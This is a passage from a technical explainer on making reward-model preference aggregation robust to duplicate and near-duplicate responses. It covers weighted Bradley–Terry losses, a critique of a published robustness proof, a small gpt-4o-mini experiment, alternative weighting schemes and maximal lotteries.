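The averages are the same as before the duplication, and *a* leads again. Since *c* and *c*′ have identical win rates, the split between them doesn't have to be even. Weights of 0.01 and 0.32 would give the same result, and so would a thousand duplicates with a joint weight of one third.

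With λ = 0.1, the fitted scores are about 0.09 for *a*, 0 for *b* and −0.09 for *c*, both before and after the duplicate is added. Adding an exact duplicate never changes the scores under this loss, because the equation that the original satisfied before still holds for both the original and the duplicate.

But *a* stays ahead of *b* only if *c* and its copies together occupy less than about 42% of the reference space. After one duplication, the standard loss in effect gives them half, so *b* wins under that loss. If *c* had occupied half of the reference space from the start, the weighted loss would have put *b* first with or without a duplicate.

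### Equal weights and the standard loss

If the alternatives are spread evenly, so that each of the *m* alternatives has weight 1/*m*, reweighting should make no difference. Procaccia and colleagues claim this in the published paper, on the grounds that the weighted loss is then a scaled version of the standard loss. This isn't quite right. Substituting 1/*m* gives

$$L_w(r) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[-\sum_{x,y} p(x \succ y)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{m\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2\right]$$

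The bracket is the standard loss with a penalty constant of *m*λ instead of λ. The two methods agree only if the developer rescales the constant.

In the earlier example with a 75% win rate and λ = 0.1, the standard loss gives a gap of 0.88 between the two scores. The weighted loss gives about 0.74, the same as the standard loss with λ = 0.2. With 1,000 alternatives, λ = 0.1 in the weighted loss corresponds to λ = 100 in the standard loss.

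This does not change the ranking, since with equal weights both losses rank by average win rate regardless of the constant. It matters when comparing the sizes of the scores, because using the same λ for both losses shrinks the weighted scores more. The same factor of *m* is also missing from the paper's version of the win-rate identity for the standard loss.

The rescaling also explains why an exact copy of *x* doesn't change the weighted loss's scores in the 75% example. They are 0.37 and −0.37 with or without the copy. Under the standard loss, the copy widened the gap because the number of comparison terms grows with the square of *m*, while the number of penalty terms grows only with *m*. The weighted loss averages both parts, so their balance stays the same.

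### An estimate for the whole reference space

The weights make duplicates harmless, but Procaccia and colleagues give a better reason for using them. They show that the weighted loss estimates the loss a developer would minimise if annotators had compared every pair of points in the reference space.

To see this, draw two points *s* and *t* from *S* at random and replace each with its nearest alternative, written ŝ and t̂. The chance that this produces the pair *x* and *y* is *w*(*x*)*w*(*y*). Averaging the loss over all such draws therefore gives exactly the weighted loss:

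$$L_w(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s,t}\Big[-p(\hat{s} \succ \hat{t})\,\ln \sigma\big(r(\hat{s})-r(\hat{t})\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[r(\hat{s})^2\big]$$

Each unobserved point takes the win rates and score of the nearest observed alternative. This is a crude estimate, like assuming that every place has the same temperature as its nearest weather station. But it makes the loss resist near-duplicates, just as adding a second station next to the first barely changes the estimated national average.

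Because annotators' rewards are assumed to change gradually, using the win rate of a point's nearest alternative in place of the point's own gives an error of at most *Kh*/4, where *h* is the distance between them. The weighted average win rate of *x* therefore differs from its true average against random points of *S* by at most *K*/4 times the average distance to the nearest alternative. With a few hundred responses in a high-dimensional space, that average distance may be too large for the bound to be informative.

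On this reading, the method is still a Borda count, but the distribution of opponents stays fixed when a language model produces near-duplicates. An alternative in a part of the response space that had not been covered can still change the scores, as it should, because it replaces win rates inferred from other alternatives with observed ones. The developer has to choose the distribution, though, and a uniform one gives equal weight to equal volumes of the response space, even where nobody would write the responses.

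### The published proof

The robustness theorem concerns a copy *x*′ at a distance of at most ε from some alternative *x*. Adding it changes the loss in three ways: the weights change, the set of alternatives grows by one, and the copy brings win rates slightly different from the original's. Procaccia and colleagues make these changes one at a time, using two intermediate losses:

| Loss | Alternatives | Weights | Win rates of the copy |
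|---|---|---|---|
| Before | *M* | Old | None |
| First intermediate | *M* | New, with the copy's weight added to *x* | None |
| Second intermediate | *M* and *x*′ | New | Same as those of *x* |
| After | *M* and *x*′ | New | Its own |

The first step changes the weights. Since *x* and *x*′ are close, the copy can take a point from another alternative *y* only if the point is almost as close to *x* as to *y*. Such points form a thin strip along the border between *x* and *y*, so each merged weight changes by an amount of order ε. The penalty bounds the scores, so the loss at any relevant set of scores also changes by an amount of order ε.

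A small change in the loss doesn't automatically mean a small change in the scores that minimise it. If the loss were almost flat near its minimum, a slight tilt could move the minimum a long way. The penalty rules this out by giving the loss some curvature. If a set of scores has a loss within *e* of the minimum, then each score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2e}{\lambda\, w_{\min}}}$$

of its best value, where *w*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest weight. Since *e* is of order ε, the scores change by an amount of order √ε.

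The second step, from one intermediate loss to the other, changes no scores. If *x* and *x*′ have the same win rates, the identity gives them the same equation, and because *F* is strictly increasing, they have the same score. In every other equation, the two together then contribute exactly what one opponent with their combined weight would.

In the last step, the copy gets its own win rates, which differ from the original's by order ε. By the same curvature argument, this changes the scores by order √ε. Adding up the three steps shows that both parts of the definition hold.

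There is a slip in the last step. It compares two losses that both include the copy, so *w*<sub>min</sub> should be the smallest weight *after* the copy joins. The January 2025 preprint uses the smallest weight before. The difference matters because a new copy can leave its original with almost nothing. In the square, a copy at (1 − ε, 1) leaves the original with a weight of ε/4. Putting that into the formula, with *e* equal to a constant *C* times ε, gives

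$$\sqrt{\frac{2C\varepsilon}{\lambda\,\varepsilon/4}} = \sqrt{\frac{8C}{\lambda}}$$

The ε cancels, so the bound doesn't shrink however close the copy is. As written, the step doesn't prove what it needs to.

The theorem is still true. The curvature argument fails only for alternatives with a tiny weight, and the identity determines their scores anyway, since an alternative's own weight drops out of its equation. But if the loss is minimised only approximately, such an alternative could end up with a badly wrong score, because the error adds almost nothing to the loss. A neural network would probably avoid this, since it tends to give nearly identical inputs nearly identical scores.

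### A more direct proof

The following argument uses the win-rate identity instead of the curvature of the loss, which avoids the smallest weight and gives a better rate. It doesn't come from Procaccia and colleagues or any other published source.

Start with the copy and its original. Let *r*′ and *w*′ be the scores and weights after the copy joins, and suppose *x* scores at least as high as *x*′ (the other case is the same with the names exchanged). Subtract the identity for *x*′ from the identity for *x*:

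$$\lambda\big[r'(x)-r'(x')\big] + \sum_y w'(y)\big[\sigma(r'(x)-r'(y)) - \sigma(r'(x')-r'(y))\big] = \sum_y w'(y)\big[p(x \succ y)-p(x' \succ y)\big]$$

The second term on the left can't be negative, because the logistic function increases. On the right, no win rate differs by more than *K*ε/4, and the weights add up to 1. Hence

$$|r'(x)-r'(x')| \le \frac{K\varepsilon}{4\lambda}$$

This shows that the first half of the definition is met. The argument doesn't require ε to be small, so it holds for any two alternatives in any dataset. With *K* = 2 and λ = 0.1, alternatives 0.01 apart can differ in score by at most 0.05.

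The second half of the argument uses the old alternative whose score changes most, *z*, and the size of that change, Δ. We can assume the score rises, since the argument for a fall is the same with the signs reversed. No other old alternative has risen by more than *z*, so the difference between *z*'s score and each of theirs, *z*'s minus the other's, is at least as high as before. The fitted scores therefore predict that *z* beats each of them at least as often as before.

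The observed win rates among the old alternatives haven't changed. If the weights hadn't changed either, and *x*′ behaved exactly like *x*, the right side of *z*'s identity would have risen by at least λΔ while the left side stayed still. That is impossible unless Δ is zero. Any actual rise must come from the two things that did change:

- The copy takes some share η of the reference space from alternatives other than *x*. The gap between *z*'s observed and predicted win rates lies between −1 and 1 for every opponent, so moving this weight from one opponent to another contributes at most 2η.
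- The copy differs slightly from *x* as an opponent. Its observed results against *z* differ by at most *K*ε/4. Its score differs by at most *K*ε/(4λ), which changes the predicted results by at most a quarter of that.

Together these give

$$\lambda\Delta \;\le\; 2\eta + \frac{K\varepsilon}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{4\lambda}\right)$$

The points that the copy takes from *y* lie in a strip along the border between *x* and *y*. The strip is at most *D*ε/‖*x* − *y*‖ wide, where *D* is the greatest distance between two points of *S*, so for a fixed dataset η is at most a constant times ε. In the square, η is 0.045 for a copy 0.1 away and 0.005 for one 0.01 away.

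So the scores change in proportion to ε, not √ε as under the published bound.

This argument uses only the win rates, so the individual annotators' reward functions could be anything as long as the win rates change gradually across the space. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem with this weaker assumption. The proof uses the geometry of the regions only through η, so it would work for any weights that add up to 1 and keep a copy from taking much weight from distant alternatives.

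The bound is loose in practice. If *a*, *b* and *c* of the three-type population are at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), *K* must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. With λ = 0.1 and a copy of *c* at (0.99, 1), the bound allows a score to change by about 0.5. If the copy has *c*'s win rates, the largest actual change is about 0.003, in *b*'s score.

### Does the safe distance depend on the dataset?

The strip between *x* and *y* widens as the two points get closer, which suggests that copies must be closer in a crowded dataset. The original definition allows for this, but the survey's doesn't.

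But moving weight between two close opponents hardly matters, because *z* has nearly the same results against both. If they are a distance *h* apart, each unit of weight that moves between them changes the sum by at most

$$\frac{K}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{4\lambda}\right)h$$

The strip's width is at most *D*ε/*h*, and *h* cancels in the product, so the bound depends on how many alternatives there are but not on how crowded they are.

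A little more work removes the number as well. Draw a straight line outwards from *x*. For the point at distance *t* along it, let *y* be the nearest old alternative and let φ be how much farther the point is from *x* than from *y*. As *t* grows, φ starts at zero and never falls, and the copy can take only points where φ is at most ε. If *h* is the distance between *x* and *y*, and φ′ is the slope of φ, the law of cosines gives

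$$h^2 = \varphi^2 + 2t(t-\varphi)\,\varphi' \quad\text{and so}\quad h \le \varepsilon + D\sqrt{2\varphi'}$$

The slopes add up to at most ε along the part of the line that the copy can take, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *h* adds up to at most *D*ε + *D*√(2*D*ε) there. Combining the lines in all directions bounds the total effect by a constant times √ε for small ε. The constant depends on the reference space, *K* and λ, but not on the dataset.

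One safe distance therefore works for every dataset in a given reference space, so the theorem is true as Halpern and colleagues word it. But this brings back the square root and involves a constant that can become enormous in a space with many dimensions.

### Many copies at once

The definition permits changes in score that could add up over a thousand copies. The direct proof rules this out because it does not assume there is only one copy.

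If any number of copies lie within ε of the same original, each still scores within *K*ε/(4λ) of it. When the copies are opponents, their small differences from the original have no greater combined effect than before, because their weights add up to at most 1. The points they gain from other alternatives all lie in the same strips as before, because a point closest to a copy is at most ε farther from the original than from that copy. The general bound for one copy therefore holds for any number of copies. If several originals have copies, their strips add up, but the number of copies of each still doesn't matter.

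The standard loss has no such limit. With enough copies of *c* in the three-type population, its ranking follows the win rates against *c* alone, which puts *b* first and *a* last.

The number of copies can still matter a little within the bound. On the square, *a* leads *b* by 1.6 percentage points in weighted average win rate. Suppose copies of *c* share its win rates. A copy at (0.9, 1) reduces the lead to 0.15 points. A second at (1, 0.9) takes another part of the square, which raises the joint weight of *c* and its copies from 0.420 to 0.435 and puts *b* ahead. Someone could therefore change the ranking with two well-placed copies at a distance of 0.1. If the copies had to stay within 0.01 of *c*, their joint weight with *c* could never exceed about 0.382, and no number of them would be enough.

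All these distances are between a copy and an alternative in the original dataset. A chain of responses, each 0.01 from the last, can cross the square in a hundred steps, and the response at the far end is a different answer. The weighted loss gives that answer its own region, as it would if someone had written it from scratch.

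## 2025 and 2026: the experimental test and the dependence on distance

The theory assumes exact win rates for every pair of alternatives and a reference space chosen in advance, but real preference datasets include neither. Procaccia and colleagues therefore added a small experiment to their 2025 paper, in which one language model both wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated the people judging them.

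### Describing Paris

For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, with repeats allowed, and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a brief description of Paris focused on each. They then drew one of three annotator types, told the model to answer as a visitor with that type's tastes, and asked which description it preferred.

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
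|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really likes | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really likes |
| Food | very uninterested | really likes | mildly interested |

This is the three-type population in everyday words, with romance as *a*, art as *b* and food as *c*. Each of the two datasets had 1,000 comparisons, but the second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic. The annotator prompts stayed the same and didn't mention restaurants, so the model had to infer a visitor's opinion of restaurants from their opinion of food.

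It's easy to work out what the standard loss ought to do here. Suppose annotators always choose the topic they like more, treat restaurants as food, and toss a coin when the topics match. The average win rates are then:

| Dataset | Romance | Art | Food and restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three topics | 53.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| With restaurants added | 50.0% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Adding restaurants raises the share of food descriptions from a third to a half. Art beats food 70% of the time, but romance beats food only 40% of the time, so art overtakes romance.

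Procaccia and colleagues turned each description into an embedding, then reduced it to 1,500 numbers with principal component analysis, which shifts and rotates the axes. For each loss and dataset, they trained small neural networks with 32-unit hidden layers on these numbers. They averaged the results over 20 runs and compared each topic's mean score.

Under the standard loss, romance scored highest on the first dataset and art on the second, as expected from the win rates. Under the weighted loss, each topic's mean score was roughly the same on both datasets. That test used the 1,500-dimensional unit cube as its reference space. Since much of the cube corresponds to no reasonable answer, the researchers also tried a narrower space, containing only points whose coordinates are all within a factor of two of the corresponding coordinates of some observed description. With this space, romance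 scored highest on both datasets.

### What the experiment leaves out

Procaccia and colleagues present this experiment as an illustration, and it is too limited to be more than that. It used only one question and no human annotators. Nobody trained a language model on the resulting rewards, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot's answers would have changed noticeably.

The researchers also steered every description towards a single topic. They concede that a plain request to describe Paris would probably produce more balanced answers, and they draw no conclusion about how common near-duplicates are in practice. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to arise naturally but give no counts. Delemazure's group statements include many perfect clones, which also suggests that near-duplicates arise naturally, but sets of four statements are quite different from a preference dataset.

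Procaccia and colleagues say that the datasets are large enough to rule out chance as the only explanation for the reversal under the standard loss. This seems a little optimistic. If annotators behave as in the calculation above, romance should lead art by 3.3 percentage points in the first dataset, with a standard error of about 2.5, and art should lead by 5 points in the second, with a standard error of about 3. Roughly one pair of datasets in seven would then fail to show the reversal. Averaging over 20 training runs doesn't reduce this sampling error unless each run used new comparisons.

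The stability of the weighted loss is harder to interpret, because a network that scored every description close to zero would also look stable. The weighted loss shrinks scores more than the standard loss if both use the same penalty constant, but the January 2025 preprint gives neither the constant nor the weights the descriptions received. Training once more with the same weights shuffled at random among the descriptions would have been an easy way to check that the weights were responsible.

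### Random points in 1,500 dimensions

Procaccia and colleagues estimated the weights by sampling, because nobody can compute the regions exactly in so many dimensions. They drew 100,000 random points from the reference space and counted how many were nearest to each description.

There are enough points for some purposes. With about 2,000 descriptions, each gets 50 points on average, so the typical error in an average weight is about 14%. A description with a tenth of the average weight gets about five points, and the error in its weight is about 45%. The error for a whole topic that holds a third of the space is only about 0.15 percentage points.

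The location of the random points is a bigger concern. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so no two descriptions can be more than 2 apart. Principal component analysis puts the origin at the average description. If the cube runs from 0 to 1 along each axis, as in the paper's two-dimensional example, a random point in it is about √(1500/3) ≈ 22 from the origin. Every random point would therefore be far from every description, and the nearest description might be 22.1 away while another is 22.2 away.

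The squared distance from a random point *s* to a description *x* is

$$\lVert s-x\rVert^2 = \lVert s\rVert^2 - 2\,s\cdot x + \lVert x\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every description, so *s* goes to the description with the largest value of *s*·*x* − ‖*x*‖²/2. This value depends mostly on how far *x* extends in the direction of *s*. Averaged over the cube, *s*·*x* is half the sum of *x*'s coordinates, so descriptions whose coordinates have a large sum tend to get more weight.

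That sum has no meaning, because principal component analysis leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary. Reversing an axis changes the sums, and therefore the weights, even though the distance between any two descriptions stays the same. Centring the cube on the average description would remove this problem, but the random points would still be about 11 away.

The narrower reference space also has a problem with volume. Taken literally, it is a collection of boxes, one for each description. If one description's coordinates are all 1% larger than another's, its box has 1.01^1,500 (about three million) times the volume, so a uniform sample would hardly ever land in the smaller box.

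This is consistent with the robustness theorem, which holds for any reference space of finite volume. Two near-identical descriptions stick out in nearly the same directions, so they share the same random points and their joint weight stays about the same. But two freshly written paragraphs about food may not be close enough for that. If a thousand of them each stick out in a slightly different direction, each can get points of its own, and the topic's weight then grows with the number of paragraphs. The stable scores suggest that this didn't happen to a harmful extent in the Paris data, but a table of each topic's total weight would have shown whether it did.

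### When the weights choose the winner

In the three-type population, the weighted loss keeps *a* ahead of *b* only while *c* and its copies have less than about 42% of the total weight. The threshold comes from two gaps in the win rates. Against an opponent drawn from *a* or *b*, alternative *a* has a win rate 0.139 higher than *b*'s. Against *c*, it has a win rate 0.189 lower. If *w* is the total weight of *c* and its copies, *a* leads in weighted average win rate when

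$$0.139\,(1-w) > 0.189\,w$$

which means *w* < 0.425. For annotators who never make a mistake, as in the Paris calculation, the threshold is 0.40. Food's share of the descriptions went from 0.33 to 0.50, so it crossed the threshold under the standard loss.

The weighted loss is supposed to stop copies from pushing *w* across the line, but the reference space determines which side *w* starts on. If *a*, *b* and *c* are at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of the unit square, *c* has a weight of 0.375 and *a* wins. If the square is extended to the right to make a rectangle two units wide, the new half splits evenly between *b* and *c*, and *c*'s weight rises to 0.875/2, or 0.4375. Now *b* wins, even though the annotators, the alternatives and the distances between them have not changed. A developer can therefore change the winner by drawing the boundary a bit generously on one side.

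Someone who contributes responses can also change the weights without copying. If the reference space is the interval from 0 to 1, with *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.8, each has a weight of 0.50.

- A copy of *a* at 0.21 moves the border with *b* from 0.50 to 0.505, so *a* and its copy together have 0.505.
- A variant of *a* at 0.5 moves the border to 0.65, so *a* and its variant together have 0.65.

A thousand copies between 0.2 and 0.21 would still add only 0.005, while one response in the middle of the gap adds 0.15, so spreading variants out can be effective even when copying is not.

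Raising an alternative's weight helps whichever alternatives do well against it, not the alternative itself, because weight only makes an alternative count for more as an opponent. This can change the winner. Suppose the three-type alternatives lie on the interval, with *c* at 0.1, *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.9. Then *c* has a weight of 0.30 and *a* wins. Adding a copy of *c* at 0.11 raises the combined weight of *c* and its copy to 0.305, and *a* still wins. Adding a variant at 0.4 instead raises the combined weight to 0.45, and *b* wins, provided that annotators judge the variant exactly as they judge *c*.

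That proviso is easier to meet than it sounds, because an embedding reflects many things that annotators may not care about, such as length, tone or layout. A supporter of *b* could write *c*'s answer as a letter, a list and a dialogue. The three versions would be far apart in the embedding space but equally easy for *b* to beat.

This isn't a flaw if the variant really is a new answer. But the weights depend only on distance, so they can't distinguish a new answer from an old one phrased in an unfamiliar way.

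### Opposite meanings and frequent answers

Conversely, two texts can be close together but mean opposite things, such as "Paris is worth a week" and "Paris isn't worth a week". Such a pair breaks the assumption that rewards change gradually with distance.

The damage is smaller than one might expect. If every alternative has its own free score, the two sentences get different scores, because each score depends on that sentence's own win rates. However, when the sentences serve as opponents, they share one region, possibly very unevenly, so one of the two views may hardly count. A neural network may also give both sentences similar scores because their inputs are similar, but it would do so under the standard loss as well.

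A developer can at least check for the problem by asking annotators to compare alternatives that the embedding places close together. If annotators consistently prefer one member of a close pair, the embedding is missing something they care about. This check requires extra comparisons of the kind that seems least informative when the embedding is good.

Another objection is that an answer may be frequent for good reason. Halpern and colleagues reply that the number of variants is partly an artefact of sampling. This reply is fairly strong for a preference dataset, where six paraphrases from a language model don't show that six people agree. The preferences come from the annotators, and the weights don't apply to them.

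But it can be reasonable to count opponents as often as the model produces them, because a developer may want to know whether a response is better than what the model would otherwise have written. The average win rate against the model's own samples, including paraphrases, measures this. Weighting by uniqueness instead measures performance against every region equally. Either can be appropriate, depending on what the scores are for.

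The objection is stronger where each item does come from a person. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, studied news feeds, where an influence campaign can post thousands of variations on one claim. Their toy feed had 26 posts, including six similar posts from independent users. An attacker then added 20 close variants of one post. With equal weights, the campaign took up nearly half of the feed. Weights that account for closeness cut the campaign's share to about that of a few independent posts, but they also reduced the share of the six users who really agreed. Berriaud and colleagues point out that no weighting can discount the campaign's posts and spare those of the independent users if distance doesn't distinguish them.

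### One comparison per response

The researchers generated two new Paris descriptions for each comparison, so each description appeared only once. About 2,000 descriptions form nearly two million pairs, of which annotators judged 1,000. Each judged pair has a win rate of 0 or 1, and the network must estimate the win rates of all other pairs from similarities between embeddings.

Procaccia and colleagues made the data sparse to match common practice. To remedy the sparsity, they suggest clustering responses by common features and treating each cluster as one alternative, which they call a meta-alternative. Clustering the first Paris dataset by topic would leave three alternatives with about 222 comparisons for each pair, enough to estimate a win rate to within three or four percentage points.

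Food and restaurants might still form separate clusters in the second dataset. These clusters would then be near-copies of each other, and the weighted loss would have an effect. But clustering has the same weakness at its boundaries as merging near-copies does. Procaccia and colleagues leave open how different clustering schemes affect either loss.

Their theory also doesn't cover datasets with many questions, where annotators leave most pairs uncompared. The researchers expect similar results to hold in that case but don't prove them.

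In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance and the reference space. They write that "the invariance holds relative to a fixed geometry".

### Weights from overlapping balls

Berriaud and Wattenhofer proposed different weights in February 2025, a few weeks after the Procaccia preprint. They had three complaints about uniqueness weights. The choice of reference space is arbitrary, two near-copies can get very different weights, and the weights jump when a near-copy becomes an exact one. (The earlier example on the unit square shows the last two.)

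They began with the properties that weights ought to have, whatever the formula:

- **Positivity:** every alternative gets some weight.
- **Symmetry:** if a rearrangement of the alternatives preserves all the distances between them, an alternative gets the same weight as the one whose place it takes.
- **Clone fairness:** alternatives that are close together get nearly equal weights.
- **Continuity:** moving the alternatives slightly changes their weights only slightly.
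- **Locality:** adding a near-copy of *x* hardly changes the weights of alternatives farther than some fixed distance from *x*.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer left one appealing property off the list because it conflicts with symmetry and clone fairness, as they show in an example with four points. This property would require a group of near-copies to get almost the same total weight as a single alternative in their place.

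Suppose one point is at the origin and three are in a tiny cluster at a distance of 1. The cluster counts as roughly one position, so by symmetry it should have a total weight of 1/2. If its three points form an equilateral triangle facing the origin, they are interchangeable and each gets 1/6. If two of them are instead much closer to each other than to the third, the close pair counts as one point, so the third point gets 1/4 and each member of the pair gets 1/8. The whole cluster can shrink towards a single point while the pair stays much closer still. All three points then become arbitrarily close together, but the third still has twice the weight of each of the other two, which violates clone fairness.

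Their own weights use a ball of radius *r* around each alternative. Every point covered by at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally among the alternatives within *r* of it. The weight of *x* in a set *M* is its share of the total vote:

$$g_r(x) = \frac{1}{V}\int_{B_r(x)} \frac{1}{|M \cap B_r(z)|}\,dz$$

Here *B<sub>r</sub>*(*x*) is the ball around *x*, and *V* is the volume that all the balls cover together. The developer chooses a radius instead of a reference space.

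On the interval example with *r* = 0.2, *a* covers the stretch from 0 to 0.4 and *b* the stretch from 0.6 to 1, so each has half the weight. A copy of *a* at 0.21 covers 0.01 to 0.41. It shares a length of 0.39 with *a*, and each has 0.01 to itself. Dividing the shared part equally gives each a length of 0.205 out of a total of 0.81, which is a weight of 0.253. Uniqueness weights would give them 0.205 and 0.300. The split is now fair, and the joint weight of 0.506 is almost the same as before.

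A variant at 0.5 covers 0.3 to 0.7, which overlaps a little with both *a* and *b*. The weights are 0.35 for *a*, 0.30 for the variant and 0.35 for *b*. *a*'s side therefore has 0.65, the same as with uniqueness weights, so spreading out helps it just as much.

### Which property does a reward model need?

Clone fairness is probably desirable for a benchmark, since each task's weight determines how much that task contributes to the final score. In the weighted Bradley–Terry loss, however, an alternative's own weight cancels out of the equation for its score. The scores are protected instead by the stability of the joint weight, the property that Berriaud and Wattenhofer gave up.

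If *x* is at 0.2 and *y* is at 0.4, again with *r* = 0.2, their balls overlap by half and each has a weight of 0.5. Adding an exact copy of *x* means that votes in the overlap are split three ways instead of two, with two of the three parts going to *x* and its copy. Their joint weight rises to 0.556, and with more copies it approaches two thirds. Moving the copy closer to *x* can't prevent this increase, because the copy is already at distance zero.

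Suppose *x* beats *y* 75% of the time and λ = 0.1. Under the weighted loss with these weights, the copy moves the scores of *x* and *y* from 0.37 and −0.37 to about 0.33 and −0.41. This shift is harmless because the gap between the scores stays the same. But the definition of robustness requires that an exact copy leave the scores unchanged, and with more alternatives, a change in the weights can also change the ranking.

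The effect is limited because, as copies get closer to their original, they take weight only from alternatives within 2*r*, and if *r* is small, other alternatives have similar win rates against all of these. If distinct answers are always more than 2*r* apart, copies barely change the joint weight. Uniqueness weights are still the better choice for a developer who wants the full guarantee in a crowded dataset, even though they are uneven.

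Overlapping balls also have problems in high dimensions. In 1,500 dimensions, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume, so near-copies at that distance would count as almost unrelated. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the number of random points required doesn't depend on the dimension, but for 100 alternatives their bound is about 415 million points per alternative to get every weight within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and they describe faster methods, including one that reuses the same points for several radii.

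### Weights from distances alone

The 2026 paper on news feeds avoids volume altogether. Its method needs only a table of the distances between the items, so it also works with measures of similarity that don't come from points in a space. It has three steps:

1. Choose a radius and link every two items whose distance is no greater than the radius.
2. Put items in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items. Give every class an equal share of the weight, and divide it equally within the class.
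3. Repeat this for all radii from zero up to a maximum α, and average the results.

A near-copy has the same links as its original at almost every radius, so the two usually form a single class. On the interval, with α = 0.5, the copy at 0.21 forms its own class only for radii below 0.01 and joins *a* for larger radii. The variant at 0.5 has different links from both *a* and *b* at every radius, so it always gets a third of the weight.

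Starting from 0.50, the joint weight of *a*'s side under the three methods is therefore:

| Method | With a copy at 0.21 | With a variant at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness weights | 0.505 | 0.650 |
| Overlapping balls, *r* = 0.2 | 0.506 | 0.650 |
| Linked classes, α = 0.5 | 0.503 | 0.667 |

The methods divide a group's weight differently and need different amounts of computation, but they treat a variant placed halfway to the opposition the same way. The linked-class weights take a reasonable time to compute exactly. Because they satisfy clone fairness and symmetry, they can't always preserve a group's joint weight.

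Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on what a campaign can gain, however many variants it posts. If all the variants lie within a distance ρ of the target post, their total share is at most the original weight of the posts near the target plus 2*m*²ρ/α, where *m* is the number of posts before the attack and the radii are averaged evenly. An attacker can only escape the limit by making the variants less alike. The formula is very loose. In the toy feed, *m* is 26 and ρ is 0.05α, so the second term alone is about 68, although no share can exceed 1. Their simulations with random feeds of 30 posts give better evidence that the gain is limited. As the number of variants grew, the campaign's share levelled off at a value roughly proportional to ρ/α.

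The distance must still be supplied as an input. Berriaud and colleagues do not specify one, and ask only that platforms choose it in a transparent and agreed way, since a publisher's income may depend on which posts count as copies.

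## 2018 to 2026: aggregation methods that ignore exact duplicates

Uniqueness weights need an embedding, a distance and a reference space to discount a copy. But an exact duplicate also shows up in the comparisons, because it has the same win rate as its original against every other alternative and beats the original half the time. Several methods based on game theory use only the comparisons. Some return a probability distribution over the alternatives, and others use such a distribution to compute ratings.

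### A game between two lotteries

Imagine two players who each pick an alternative in secret. If the first picks *x* and the second picks *y*, the first receives the majority margin

$$M(x,y) = p(x \succ y) - p(y \succ x)$$

from the second. Players may also pick at random, with any probabilities they like, and such a distribution is called a lottery. A maximal lottery *p* never loses on average, whatever the opponent picks:

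$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists. If both players in the associated zero-sum game use it, neither can gain by changing strategy, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and note that others have since rediscovered it under different names.

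If one alternative beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. In a majority cycle, the lottery spreads its probability. The three-type population has margins of 0.279 for *a* over *b*, 0.279 for *b* over *c* and 0.099 for *c* over *a*. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

$$p(a) = \frac{0.279}{0.656} = 0.425, \qquad p(b) = \frac{0.099}{0.656} = 0.151, \qquad p(c) = \frac{0.279}{0.656} = 0.425$$

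Against an opponent who picks *a*, the lottery gains 0.425 × 0.099 through *c* and loses 0.151 × 0.279 through *b*. Both products are 0.042, so the lottery breaks even. It also breaks even against *b* and *c*. Although *b* came second under the standard loss, its share is small because *b* is in the lottery to offset *a*'s losses to *c*, and *c* beats *a* so narrowly that a little *b* is enough.

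Adding *c*′, an exact duplicate of *c*, leaves *a* with probability 0.425 and *b* with 0.151, while *c* and *c*′ share 0.425, split in any way. To see why, suppose we take any maximal lottery on the four alternatives and move the probability of *c*′ to *c*. The expected margin against each original alternative stays the same, because *c* and *c*′ have identical margins. The merged lottery is therefore maximal on the original three alternatives, which have only one maximal lottery. Under the standard loss, the same duplicate put *b* ahead of *a*.

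The proof works for any alternative and any number of copies, as long as the original lottery is unique. Halpern and colleagues note that the lottery is unique except in degenerate ties.

Maximal lotteries also handle Tideman's clones, which have equal margins against outsiders but may beat one another. Together, the clones get the probability that any one of them would get if the others were removed, and they split it according to a maximal lottery among the clones alone. A decoy that every voter ranks directly below its original therefore gets zero probability and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Robustness to approximate clones doesn't guarantee this.

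*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency. Composition consistency is the stricter clone axiom that instant-runoff fails. Population consistency requires that if two separate electorates choose the same result, the combined electorate must choose it too. The paper also proves that no rule without lotteries satisfies both axioms. Earlier theorists had identified population consistency as the defining property of Borda's rule, and maximal lotteries also elect Condorcet's winner whenever there is one. The paper therefore presents its result as one possible settlement of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

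*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) confirms that even the ordinary clone criterion conflicts with population consistency if the rule can't use lotteries. Ranked pairs satisfies the clone criterion without lotteries, so it must violate population consistency.

### Nash averaging and deviation ratings

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same game while working on a different problem. They often compare programs, which they call agents, by Elo rating, a chess rating that uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that anyone can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

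Nash averaging replaces the majority margin with the log-odds of winning, finds the equilibrium lottery, and rates each agent by its average log-odds against that lottery. Switching to log-odds barely changes the lottery in the three-type population, which becomes 0.426, 0.148 and 0.426.

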